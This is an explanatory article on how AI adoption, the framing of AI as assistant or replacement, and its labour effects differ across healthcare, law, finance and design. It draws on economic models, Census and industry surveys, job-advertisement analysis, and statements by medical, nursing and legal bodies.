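# AI as helper or replacement: how adoption, descriptions and labour effects differ in healthcare, law, finance and design

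## What does it mean to say that AI augments or automates work?

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a contract clause, summarise a patient's record or write the first version of an investment memo. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employers, software vendors and researchers have disagreed about how this affects the people who used to do such work unaided. Some call the software an assistant and others call it a replacement, and the word they choose varies between healthcare, law, finance and design even where the software is much the same.

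AI augments work when a person still does the task and AI makes them faster or better at it. AI automates work when it does the task with little or no human input. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, define augmentation and automation in nearly the same way. These definitions describe a single task, but people mostly apply the words to jobs, firms and whole professions, which causes problems.

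### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes tasks as the building blocks of work. A lawyer, for example, reviews documents, questions clients, drafts, negotiates and appears in court. O*NET, a US database, breaks about 800 occupations down into tasks. AI usually enters a job through a few of its tasks, and what then happens to the others is a separate question.

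Suppose software takes over routine document review at a law firm. The task has been automated, but for the senior lawyer, who now has more attention for strategy, the change can look like augmentation. The economist Joshua Gans calls this effect the focus mechanism in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. The firm may meanwhile stop hiring the juniors who did the reviewing. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows in a formal model that a top job can survive in this way while the less expert role beneath it disappears. Employment across the legal sector might still rise if cheaper advice brings in clients who previously went without. "AI augments lawyers" and "AI replaces legal staff" could therefore both be accurate descriptions of this firm.

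Whether AI augments or automates work depends a great deal on how easily a task can be separated from the rest of the job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can either assist or perform alone. In a weak bundle, AI takes over that task and the human job shrinks to the other one. In a strong bundle, the two tasks depend on each other too closely to split, so AI improves the work and the person stays in the job. In a talk at Princeton, Garicano gave radiology as an example of a strong bundle, since radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide the hard cases. The model offers a reason why two occupations with equally capable software could fare differently, but it does not measure how strong any real bundle is.

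*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard economic account of tasks and employment. In its model, either labour or capital (machines and software) performs each task. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital (the displacement effect). This always lowers labour's share of the value produced, but it also raises productivity, which can increase demand for the work people still do. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines bring labour back into production (the reinstatement effect). Total demand for labour can rise or fall, and automation can reduce it even while productivity rises.

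The "displacement effect" refers to tasks moving from workers to machines. In everyday use, displacement means that people lose jobs or paid work because AI does tasks they used to do for a living. Automating a task does not necessarily cause that loss.

Augmentation does not guarantee that workers gain, either. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, who extend the task model to five kinds of technology, give the example of electricians. An electric cable stripper speeds up work that electricians already do, but their pay can fall if the price of an installation falls faster than output rises. A robot that installs the cable makes their expertise in that task obsolete. Fibre optics created installation work that required new expertise, and the three economists class only the creation of such new tasks as unambiguously good for workers.

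### Exposure, adoption, framing and displacement

Public discussion often conflates what AI could do, whether people use it, how they talk about it, and whether anyone loses work.

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. A commonly used measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which counts a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Tasks that would need extra software on top of the model go in a second category. Human annotators and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. A task that AI helps a worker do in half the time gets the same score as one that AI does outright, so readers can't tell from a high score whether to expect augmentation or automation.

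Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks for which AI is seen in use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, built such a measure in 2026 from its own usage records. It counts a task fully when the use is automated and by half when a person works with the model, then weights each task by the time workers spend on it. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a task on which everybody uses Claude as an assistant counts for at most half. The records also don't cover competing products. Still, much of the gap is presumably due to AI not being used for tasks it could do. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can all limit use.

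Another approach is to ask people. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and called the answer reported exposure. The linked sample of about 9,700 people leans heavily towards programmers and managers.

Adoption means actual use of AI by a firm or worker, as measured by surveys or usage records. Adoption can be high even when very little work is fully automated. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026), a synthesis of research on finance, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators. In that survey, 75% of responding financial firms already used AI, but they described only 2% of their uses as fully autonomous.

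Framing is the way a text or speaker presents AI, as support for workers or as a substitute for them. It can change while everything else stays the same. Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "augmented intelligence", which would not have changed any product or job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned of white-collar job losses, but in May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10%, which could grow to fill the day. Gans notes that this sounded much more optimistic, but points out that the same 90% could also leave less work for lawyers and reduce their number.

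Displacement can reach people who have never adopted AI themselves. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Clients may now use ChatGPT to draft the blog posts and product descriptions they once commissioned. They would call that augmentation, but the writer loses a commission, even though no employer has dismissed anyone. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, could not match individual clients to individual conversations. Of 63 categories of freelance work, 43 either were common in ChatGPT and lost ground on Upwork, or were less common in ChatGPT and gained ground.

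Exposure therefore leads to job loss only through several steps, any of which may not happen. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that exposure measures in general do not establish that a firm will adopt the technology, give it a particular task or cut a job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) argues that the last step depends on how the employer rearranges the tasks left to the human, because a job disappears when those tasks become too few or too intermittent to justify a dedicated post.

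### Six things "automation" can mean

Sisodia observes that the phrase "AI will automate finance" hides six distinct mechanisms. They apply just as well outside finance.

1. Time saved. Financial advisers at the bank Morgan Stanley have a tool that turns a client meeting into notes, a list of actions and a follow-up email for the adviser to edit.
2. Better quality. In a field experiment that Sisodia summarises, management consultants using GPT-4 produced higher-quality work on tasks within the model's abilities. On a task that the experimenters had deliberately chosen from outside them, the consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer.
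3. A task removed. Recruiters at JPMorgan Chase spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of how well a candidate would perform. The bank then took people out of the assessment step, though recruiters still choose among the candidates whom the system suggests.
4. A job recombined. Gans imagines a radiologist whose software now reads the images. The hospital might build a new role out of consulting with physicians and supervising the software, two things that used to belong to different people.
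5. Fewer staff. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report that employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as translation software has improved.
6. More demand. Upwork postings for video and animation work grew by about a third relative to the marketplace as a whole between early 2023 and late 2025.

Some of these examples have weaker support than others. The Morgan Stanley example is the company's own description of its product, and the radiologist is hypothetical, although Chin and colleagues did find that AI-related postings more often combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. The video example is the weakest. Mechanism six requires that AI made the work cheaper and that customers bought more of it as a result, but video postings may have held up because ChatGPT is little used for video. Sisodia judges that research strongly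 supports the first two mechanisms and offers emerging evidence, in some occupations, for removed tasks and reduced headcount.

Only the third of the six is automation in the strict sense. The first two are augmentation, the fifth is displacement, and the fourth and sixth describe how employers and customers respond.

### Ten people and eighty hours

A small calculation shows why time saved does not settle the number of jobs. Ten people work 40 hours a week each, 400 hours in all. Drafting takes 40% of that, or 160 hours. AI halves the drafting time, so the team gets 80 hours back, which is 20% of all its hours and as much as two full-time people work. (If drafting is the only task that AI speeds up, the theoretical exposure of this job is 40%, twice the share of time that AI actually frees.)

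The employer now has choices:

- have staff check the drafts more thoroughly, or spend longer with clients
- take on more of the same work, if customers will buy it
- offer a service for which the team never had time
- bring back in-house what it used to pay freelancers to do
- shorten the working week or cut overtime
- leave the next two vacancies unfilled, or dismiss two people.

All of these options start from the same 80 hours, and an employer can mix them. Several would leave the payroll unchanged. Which one is most profitable depends partly on demand elasticity, meaning how much more customers buy when the price falls.

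Dismissing two people is also harder than it looks, because the remaining eight would have to cover the team's other 240 hours of work, such as meetings and negotiations. Each would do 30 hours of it instead of 24. If the work moves easily between colleagues, the team only has to reschedule it, but this may be impossible if clients expect to deal with a particular person. The 80 hours saved also doesn't account for time spent checking the AI's drafts. If that takes 20 hours a week, the net saving is 60 hours, or one and a half posts.

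However, if the quality of a whole service depends on its weakest part, an hour moved from drafting to negotiation may be worth more than it was when spent on drafting. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that under this assumption workers' income can rise as AI takes over some of their tasks. Exposure indices that simply add up tasks will then overstate displacement. The model does not establish how many real jobs satisfy the assumption, which is an empirical question.

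### How augmentation turns into automation

A correct label can become outdated as the use of AI changes. Raisch and Krakowski argue that managers cannot settle permanently on augmentation, because augmentation tends to lead to automation and automation to augmentation. At the fragrance company Symrise, master perfumers worked for two years with an AI system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for promising combinations. They confirmed some of its suggestions, rejected others and added their own. By the end, their corrections during this augmentation phase had made the model good enough to automate the generation of ideas for formulas without the perfumers.

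Automating this step then augmented the tasks before and after it, which the perfumers now did with the machine. They enter the customer's requirements beforehand, and afterwards they pick a formula and refine the doses, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. People may also have to return to a task that was automated. If banking comes to need skills that JPMorgan's past employees lacked, a hiring model that learned from those employees will start to pick the wrong people, and recruiters will have to step back in.

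Two company cases are weak evidence for a general law, and both predate today's language models. Raisch and Krakowski expected the mixture of automation and augmentation to last, partly because a machine could perform only the task for which its makers had trained it. That reason is weaker now, since Anthropic sorts Claude's output into more than 30 kinds, from translations to working apps. Another of their reasons has held up better, which is that a person has to set the objective and take responsibility for the result, and can do so only with some involvement in the work and some control over it.

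## How much is AI used in each sector?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous fortnight. In the round that closed on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of firms answered yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance and 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing.

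Health care was much closer to the average. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table compiled from the Bureau's files, gives 21.9% for health care and social assistance, apparently in the same round. Law firms and design studios are both counted under professional, scientific and technical services. In a note for the Federal Reserve, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) averaged the last four rounds of 2025 and put this category at about 33% and finance at 30%. Health care averaged about 20% over the same rounds.

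By early October 2026, the rate of AI use had reached 24.6% for all firms and 27.6% for health care. Since 19 October, the U.S. Census Bureau has instead asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new term comes from an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the two weeks to 1 November, the rate was 25.0% for all firms and 25.3% for health care.

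That drop in health care could be due to chance alone, since the think tank EIG puts the standard error of sector figures at roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. Twelve-week averages are steadier, and in them the sector's lead over all firms had already shrunk from 2.9 points to 1.8 before the rewording. The differences within health care are larger, with nursing and residential care facilities using AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

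### Who answers the Census survey

The sample is about 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau divides them into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the survey every twelve weeks for a year. Answering is voluntary, and in the winter of 2025–26 only about one business in ten responded. The Bureau reweights the answers so that states, sectors and firm sizes count in their true proportions, but it can't correct for any difference in willingness to respond between firms that use AI and similar firms that don't.

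Under the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), a business with establishments in more than one sector counts towards the national figure but not towards any sector's. A hospital group that also runs an insurance company would therefore be left out of both the health care and finance figures. This matters for comparing sectors because such firms are often large, and large firms use AI more. Willison calculates that, over six rounds to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21.1% of firms with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees.

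### What firms use AI for

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Bureau added a set of extra questions about AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the replies of about 117,000 businesses. In that period 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and the researchers expected 22% to do so within six months. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used it. (The poster that summarises the paper prints the numbers 51, 54 and 52 beside these three sectors. They are industry codes, not adoption rates.)

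Of the firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Few use it in production, distribution or sourcing, and 57% use it in three functions or fewer. Businesses in every sector do marketing, so a high adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI does the work a sector is known for. A clinic that uses ChatGPT only to write its newsletter counts as an adopter, just like one that uses AI to draft patient notes.

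The Bureau also asked whether employees use AI in their own tasks, and 23% of firms said they do. This is higher than the 18% of firms that use AI in a business function, because some employees use these tools without any decision by the firm. Some firms also use AI in a function while no employee uses it for a task. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% said workers use it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

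### Task and employment answers

Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of users rely on AI only to augment tasks, and another 25% augment some tasks and also use AI to replace tasks or create new ones. These figures can't be shares of all firms that use AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, nationally, 51.5% of AI-using firms answered "none of the above" when the Bureau asked how they had applied AI to employees' tasks, so at most 48.5% reported any such effect. If the 66% is a share of that group, firms that only augment make up at most about a third of all AI users.

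About 10% of AI-using firms said that AI had replaced a task an employee used to do, and 71% of those said it had replaced only a small number of tasks. Among firms that noticed any effect on tasks, augmentation is still much more common than replacement. The largest group noticed no effect, perhaps because they use AI too little or started too recently for it to have changed anyone's work.

Only 2% of firms using AI reported that it had reduced their employment, which amounts to fewer than one in 200 of all firms. Slightly more, 2.3%, said that AI had increased employment, and 95.7% saw no change. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares these results with the Bureau's answers to the same question two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI. At that time, 2.6% of users reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. Adoption grew a great deal between the two surveys, but the share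 of users reporting job cuts did not grow.

The published 2% is only partly reassuring, because it counts every firm once, whatever its size, and the Bureau did not ask how many jobs were involved. A firm that stopped commissioning freelancers would probably answer "no change", since freelancers are not on its payroll. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a quite different survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. For the next three years, the executives predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to add 0.5%.

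Few firms reported decreases. In the Census researchers' regressions, firms were more likely to report one if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in operational changes such as training and new workflows. Employees' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link with decreases after controlling for these two factors. This may be because scattered minutes saved by individuals rarely add up to a whole job, while a firm that reorganises a whole function has to decide what to do with the time it frees.

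These are correlations, and a firm already planning to shrink may have adopted AI as part of that plan. But firms that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better commercially, so financial trouble is not an obvious explanation for the cuts.

### Why surveys disagree

Allen compared three surveys that put the US AI adoption rate near the end of 2025 at 18%, 41% and 78%. The 18% is the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI. The 41% is the share of workers who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers adults aged 18 to 64. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives and is weighted by employment, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers.

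Estimates of AI use can change greatly depending on whether firms are weighted equally or by number of employees. If 99 firms with ten workers each don't use AI, and the marketing team at one firm with 1,000 workers does, only 1% of firms use AI but about half of all workers have an employer that uses it. Most of those workers may never have used it themselves. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 account for 56% of employment.

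Allen thinks that differences in samples and in the unit counted probably explain most of the disagreement. A figure in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, published a month later, casts some doubt on this. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%, so other differences must matter a lot. The Atlanta survey counts a firm if it uses any of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. Counting only large language models lowers the 78% to 54%. Executives may also know more about what their firm does than the people who fill in the Census form, 10% to 11% of whom answer "do not know". Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say they use AI.

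The wording of the Census question has had a large effect too. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". The national rate rose from about 10% to about 18%, and most of that jump must come from the new wording. The effect varied by sector, with the rate rising by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. TechTarget reports 2025 rates of 8.3% in health care and 11.6% in finance, but these come from the old question and can't be directly compared with the 2026 figures.

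Payment records avoid the problem of survey wording. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks which of its business customers pay for AI products. More than half did in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Information and finance lead in both Ramp's records and the Census survey. Health care is behind manufacturing and retail in Ramp's records, but in the Census survey it is above the national average and retail is below it. Ramp's records leave out free tools and AI features built into other software, which may be how many clinics get their AI, and its customers may not resemble American businesses in general.

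Surveys of firms and workers also give different pictures of health care. Its firms use AI slightly more than the average firm, but its workers say they use AI less than other workers do. The worker data come from a Census household survey of 6,277 employed adults in March 2026, described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). These results can both be true because a hospital counts as an adopter even if only its billing office uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is lowest in personal service occupations and in tasks that involve manual activity or dealing directly with people or equipment. It suggests that responsibility and liability may limit use where care or safety is at stake.

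These rates don't measure how heavily people use AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half of use a week, although 69% of their firms used AI.

### Law and design in the statistics

The professional services category is a poor guide to AI use in either law or design. It also includes accountants, consultants, engineers, advertising agencies and computer services firms, and Allen notes that the data cannot be broken down. Computer services firms alone could pull the average well above the rate for law. Worker surveys have the same limitation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows use among professional services workers rising from 52.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 69.5%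 a year later, but it does not show how much of this is due to lawyers.

An older official table, *Companies using artificial intelligence, by industry*, lists legal services separately. It comes from NCSES, the US federal statistics centre for science and engineering. In 2021, 96.7% of US legal services companies used no AI, compared with 90.9% in professional services as a whole. These figures predate ChatGPT. Software could do much less with legal text then, so law may since have caught up with the wider category or even overtaken it.

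Designers are even harder to identify in official statistics, because many work for software companies, retailers or manufacturers and are counted in those sectors. The nearest comparison is with media and advertising, which the trade publication PYMNTS included in a survey covering 75 business tasks. In financial services and insurance, at least half of the firms used AI for 27 of the tasks, compared with 16 in media and advertising and 10 in healthcare. Finance leads healthcare by a wider margin here than in the Census survey, which suggests that financial firms use AI for more purposes as well as more often.

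Surveys of a single profession or regulated industry tend to give higher figures. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 74% of doctors and 70% of nurses use AI in clinical settings at least once a week. The company sells information and software to clinicians, so it has an interest in a high number. Its result is hard to reconcile with the household survey, although that survey also includes support staff. In finance, the 75% adoption rate from the UK regulators' 2024 survey is more than double the 2026 American rate, probably partly because the Census Bureau's count includes many small insurance agencies and brokers.

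For law and design, the firm and worker figures below are those for professional services as a whole.

| Sector | US firms using AI | US workers using AI at work | Closer evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 21.9% in spring 2026; 25.3% by 1 November, after rewording (Kent Applied) | Less than other workers, March 2026 (EconoTimes) | 74% of doctors and 70% of nurses weekly (Wolters Kluwer) |
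| Law | 33%, end of 2025 (Allen) | 69.5%, second quarter of 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | 3.3% of legal services companies in 2021 (NCSES) |
| Finance | 33.9%, spring 2026 (Census Bureau) | 63%, November 2025 (Allen) | 75% of responding UK firms in 2024 (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority) |
| Design | 33%, end of 2025 (Allen) | 69.5%, second quarter of 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | Media and advertising: at least half of firms use AI for 16 of 75 tasks (PYMNTS) |
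| All sectors | 19.8% in spring 2026; 25.0% by 1 November, after rewording (Kent Applied) | 41%, November 2025 (Allen) | 69% of firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) |

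## How is AI described in each profession, and by whom?

Adoption figures don't show whether people regard AI as an assistant or a substitute. Comparing these views across professions requires texts that people in every sector write for a similar purpose, and job advertisements nearly meet that requirement.

Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, analysed 157,552 English-language job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. They started with 230,922 and removed those that were in other languages, too short or incomplete. The advertisements came from public datasets, including general job boards, a European healthcare board, a site for humanitarian jobs and several collections of AI and data jobs from LinkedIn. The researchers sorted them into nine sectors: IT, healthcare, law, education, finance, design, logistics, management and sales.

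### The Framing Index

Their Framing Index (FI) scores how much closer an advertisement is to the language of assistance than to the language of replacement:

FI = similarity(Augment) − similarity(Automate)

They calculated it in five steps.

1. They drew up two lists of terms by hand. The Augment list includes "assist", "co-create" and "human-in-the-loop", and the Automate list includes "automated", "replace" and "robotic process automation".
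2. A small language model turned each term into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The average of each list's vectors became the anchor for that list.
3. The same model turned the full text of each advertisement into a vector.
4. They measured the cosine similarity between the advertisement and each anchor. For two vectors e and a, this is e·a / (‖e‖‖a‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
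5. They subtracted the second similarity from the first, then looked at how the results varied by year and sector.

Suppose an advertisement has a similarity of 0.30 to the Augment anchor and 0.22 to the Automate anchor. Its score is the difference, 0.08, which is positive, so it counts as presenting AI as a collaborator. An advertisement with similarities of 0.18 and 0.25 would score −0.07 and count as presenting AI as a replacement.

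Popa and colleagues found that advertisements in healthcare, law, education and design leaned towards the language of assistance, while those in IT and finance used more of the language of automation. Across all sectors combined, the advertisements were closer to the Augment anchor than the Automate anchor throughout the period.

### Problems with the index

The index scores the whole advertisement, not just the sentences about AI. A care home's advertisement for someone to "assist" residents with washing and dressing may score as augmentation even if the home has no AI. A software company's advertisement for a tester with experience of "automated testing" may score as automation, although automated testing is an ordinary part of a tester's job. The sectors could therefore rank in the same order even if no advertisement mentioned AI. Calculating the index separately for advertisements that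 never mention AI would show whether the order changes.

The zero point is also doubtful. Employers often mention supporting colleagues and helping customers, so a positive score may be normal for any job advertisement.

The researchers assigned sectors using lists of keywords such as "nurse", "lawyer", "designer" and "manager". A hospital looking for a software developer could easily use words from two or three of these lists. The paper presents its sector results as charts, without numerical scores or error ranges, so readers can't tell whether the gap between finance and design is large or could be due to chance.

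The paper also gives two accounts of the same sector results, and they don't match well:

| Sector | Account of each sector | Summary at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | Augmentation dominates | Mainly collaborative |
| Law | Some growth in augmentation, minimal automation | Not mentioned |
| Finance | Augmentation rises after 2022, automation is secondary | Leans towards automation |
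| Design | Not discussed | Mainly collaborative |
| IT | Augmentation dominates | Leans towards automation |

Both accounts can be true if IT and finance use more automation language than other sectors, but still use augmentation language more than automation language. In that case, all of these sectors lean towards assistance and differ only in degree.

The changes over time are less reliable than the comparison between sectors. The index peaks in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and Popa and colleagues attribute the peak to companies' emphasis on collaboration after the pandemic. But they also report that data for 2021 were scarce and that mentions of every kind of skill dropped that year. Because they counted mentions per 1,000 advertisements, a smaller number of advertisements shouldn't by itself lower the rate. A change in the mix of advertisements would explain the drop better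 and could also have produced the peak. The mix must have varied, because at least one of the datasets covers a single year.

Popa and colleagues also claim that mentions of AI skills and of routine tasks are "inversely related", which they take as confirmation that repetitive work is shrinking. However, all the correlations they report between skill categories are positive, from 0.49 upwards, so advertisements tended to mention routine tasks more often in years when they mentioned AI skills more often. Eight years of data are too few to be confident in either conclusion.

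Job advertisements make AI look more like an assistant than it is, because employers only advertise jobs they still want people to do. A company that has replaced its copywriters with software no longer advertises for copywriters, so the bias is probably greatest where replacement has gone furthest.

A modest difference in vocabulary remains. Employers use more words about helping in adverts for care, legal and design jobs, and more words about automated systems in adverts for IT and finance jobs. This may reflect how employers think about AI, but it may equally reflect the work that nurses and programmers have always done.

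### Doctors and "augmented intelligence"

Statements by professional bodies are easier to interpret because they are explicitly about AI. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors in the United States, used the term "augmented intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" when its House of Delegates adopted its first AI policy in 2018. Medical Xpress (2018) reported this as the "more appropriate term" for health care. In the announcement, *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician".

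The AMA still uses the term "augmented intelligence". Its current definition, in *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, emphasises AI's "assistive role" and adds that its design enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it. This can't be true of all AI in health care, since whether software assists or replaces someone depends on how the buyer uses it. The definition makes more sense as a statement of how the AMA wants AI to be.

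The AMA's own policies show that it knows AI in health care is not inherently assistive and can be used to replace a doctor's judgment. In June 2026 its delegates opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for a doctor's review when health insurers decide what to cover. According to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, the association also wants insurers to disclose the logic behind refusals and to have their AI tools audited regularly.

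Doctors benefit from this framing because it keeps the final decision, and the authority that goes with it, in their hands. It also gives them an argument against insurers who refuse to pay for treatment that a doctor has ordered. These interests help explain why the AMA is so firm about the doctor's role but fairly relaxed about the technology itself, though they don't make it wrong about patient safety. In 2026, more than 80% of doctors told the AMA that they use AI in their work, twice the proportion in 2023, and over three-quarters said it improves their ability to care for patients.

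### Nurses disagree about the threat

National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, with more than 225,000 members, describes AI very differently from these doctors. It expects hospitals to use AI to "displace" registered nurses from the physical care of patients because, it argues in *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care*, hospitals want cheaper labour. The union objects, for example, to software used to set nurse staffing for each shift based on estimates of how ill patients are, to sensors that let a technician elsewhere watch patients, and to automatically generated care plans.

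Much of the union's worry is about deskilling. It argues that AI breaks a nurse's knowledge into separate tasks, which hospitals can then give to less skilled workers. In the terms of Garicano and colleagues' model, the union believes that nursing is a strong bundle and that hospitals are treating it as a weak one. It can therefore argue both that AI will never replace a nurse's expertise and that employers are using AI to replace nurses, because a hospital can cut a post even if the software does the work badly.

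National Nurses United says that nurses welcome technology that complements their skills at the bedside. But in December 2025 its president, Mary Turner, said that hospitals and technology companies had failed to show that AI does this. In *NNU on Trump executive order seeking to ban state A.I. regulation*, she described AI as "intended to fragment, deskill, and replace our professional practice".

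*The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) calls the union one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against AI in its members' workplaces. During a New York strike in early 2026, some nurses carried signs reading "Pay me like one of your AI robots".

Presenting AI as a replacement helps a union because it gives members a reason to organise and makes software purchases a subject for bargaining. In November, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won limits on AI in a new contract.

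The American Nurses Association (ANA), a professional body that says it represents more than five million registered nurses, describes AI in terms much closer to the AMA's. Its position statement calls for technology to support nurses' judgment "rather than replace it", according to its guidance on AI. In April 2026 it brought together nursing leaders from practice, education, regulation and industry to discuss the risks. The list that the ANA (2026) published afterwards includes too much reliance on AI's output, unclear liability, biased algorithms, extra mental workload and a lack of nursing-specific standards, but not job loss.

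The association wants nurses to write the rules for AI, and it would presumably have a large part in writing them. That gives it a reason to maintain good relations with employers and vendors. A union negotiating for the staff of a particular hospital has more reason to ask who will lose their job. These two organisations differ at least as much as any two sectors in the job advertisements, so nursing has no single description of AI.

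### One hospital, two descriptions

A dispute at Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, shows how much can depend on how AI is described. On 28 May 2026 the group told 12 utilisation review nurses in writing that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. These nurses read patients' records and argued to insurers that treatment was necessary.

The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an affiliate of National Nurses United, said Montefiore was replacing "real nurses" with AI-powered software. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12 nurses, asked the hospital to "use AI to support us instead of replacing us" and to keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

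Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". The Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described the new technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Another of the nurses, Ajita Mathew, said management had told them the product was not AI. Mathew had also heard that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, but didn't know whether this would be a nurse or a machine.

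Each side describes the software in a way that supports its case. If the software is AI that replaces clinical judgment, the hospital has to answer for patient safety, and the union can argue, as it does, that the layoffs break the contract its members had just won by striking. If the software only moves paperwork, the layoffs look like an ordinary administrative change. Neither description establishes how much of the nurses' work the software can do. Both may be partly right, if a simple program is taking over the paperwork while the nurses' clinical judgment goes unreplaced.

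### Lawyers and judges

Bar associations describe AI much as the AMA does, but without a special name for it. The American Bar Association's AI task force published its final report in December 2025. By then, lawyers had moved from debating whether to use AI to debating how to govern it, according to LawNext's *AI Has Moved from Experiment to Infrastructure for the Legal Profession* (2025). The report also covers guidelines for judges. Their main principle is that AI may assist judges but can never replace their judgment. Judges remain solely responsible for decisions issued in their names.

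The American Bar Association's ethics guidance has a similar message. Its Formal Opinion 512 warns that lawyers "may not abdicate their responsibilities by relying solely" on generative AI for tasks that need professional judgment, as quoted in the National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. This version of the assistant framing has more force than the name "augmented intelligence" because it limits what lawyers may do, and a lawyer who breaks the rule could be disciplined.

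The Law Society (2026), which represents solicitors in England and Wales, says that technology can allow "more time to focus on original thinking and innovation", and stresses that human oversight is an ongoing requirement. Richard Atkinson, writing as the society's president in *AI-powered law must make justice fair and equal for all*, argued that AI can make legal services more affordable but needs human oversight to keep clients safe.

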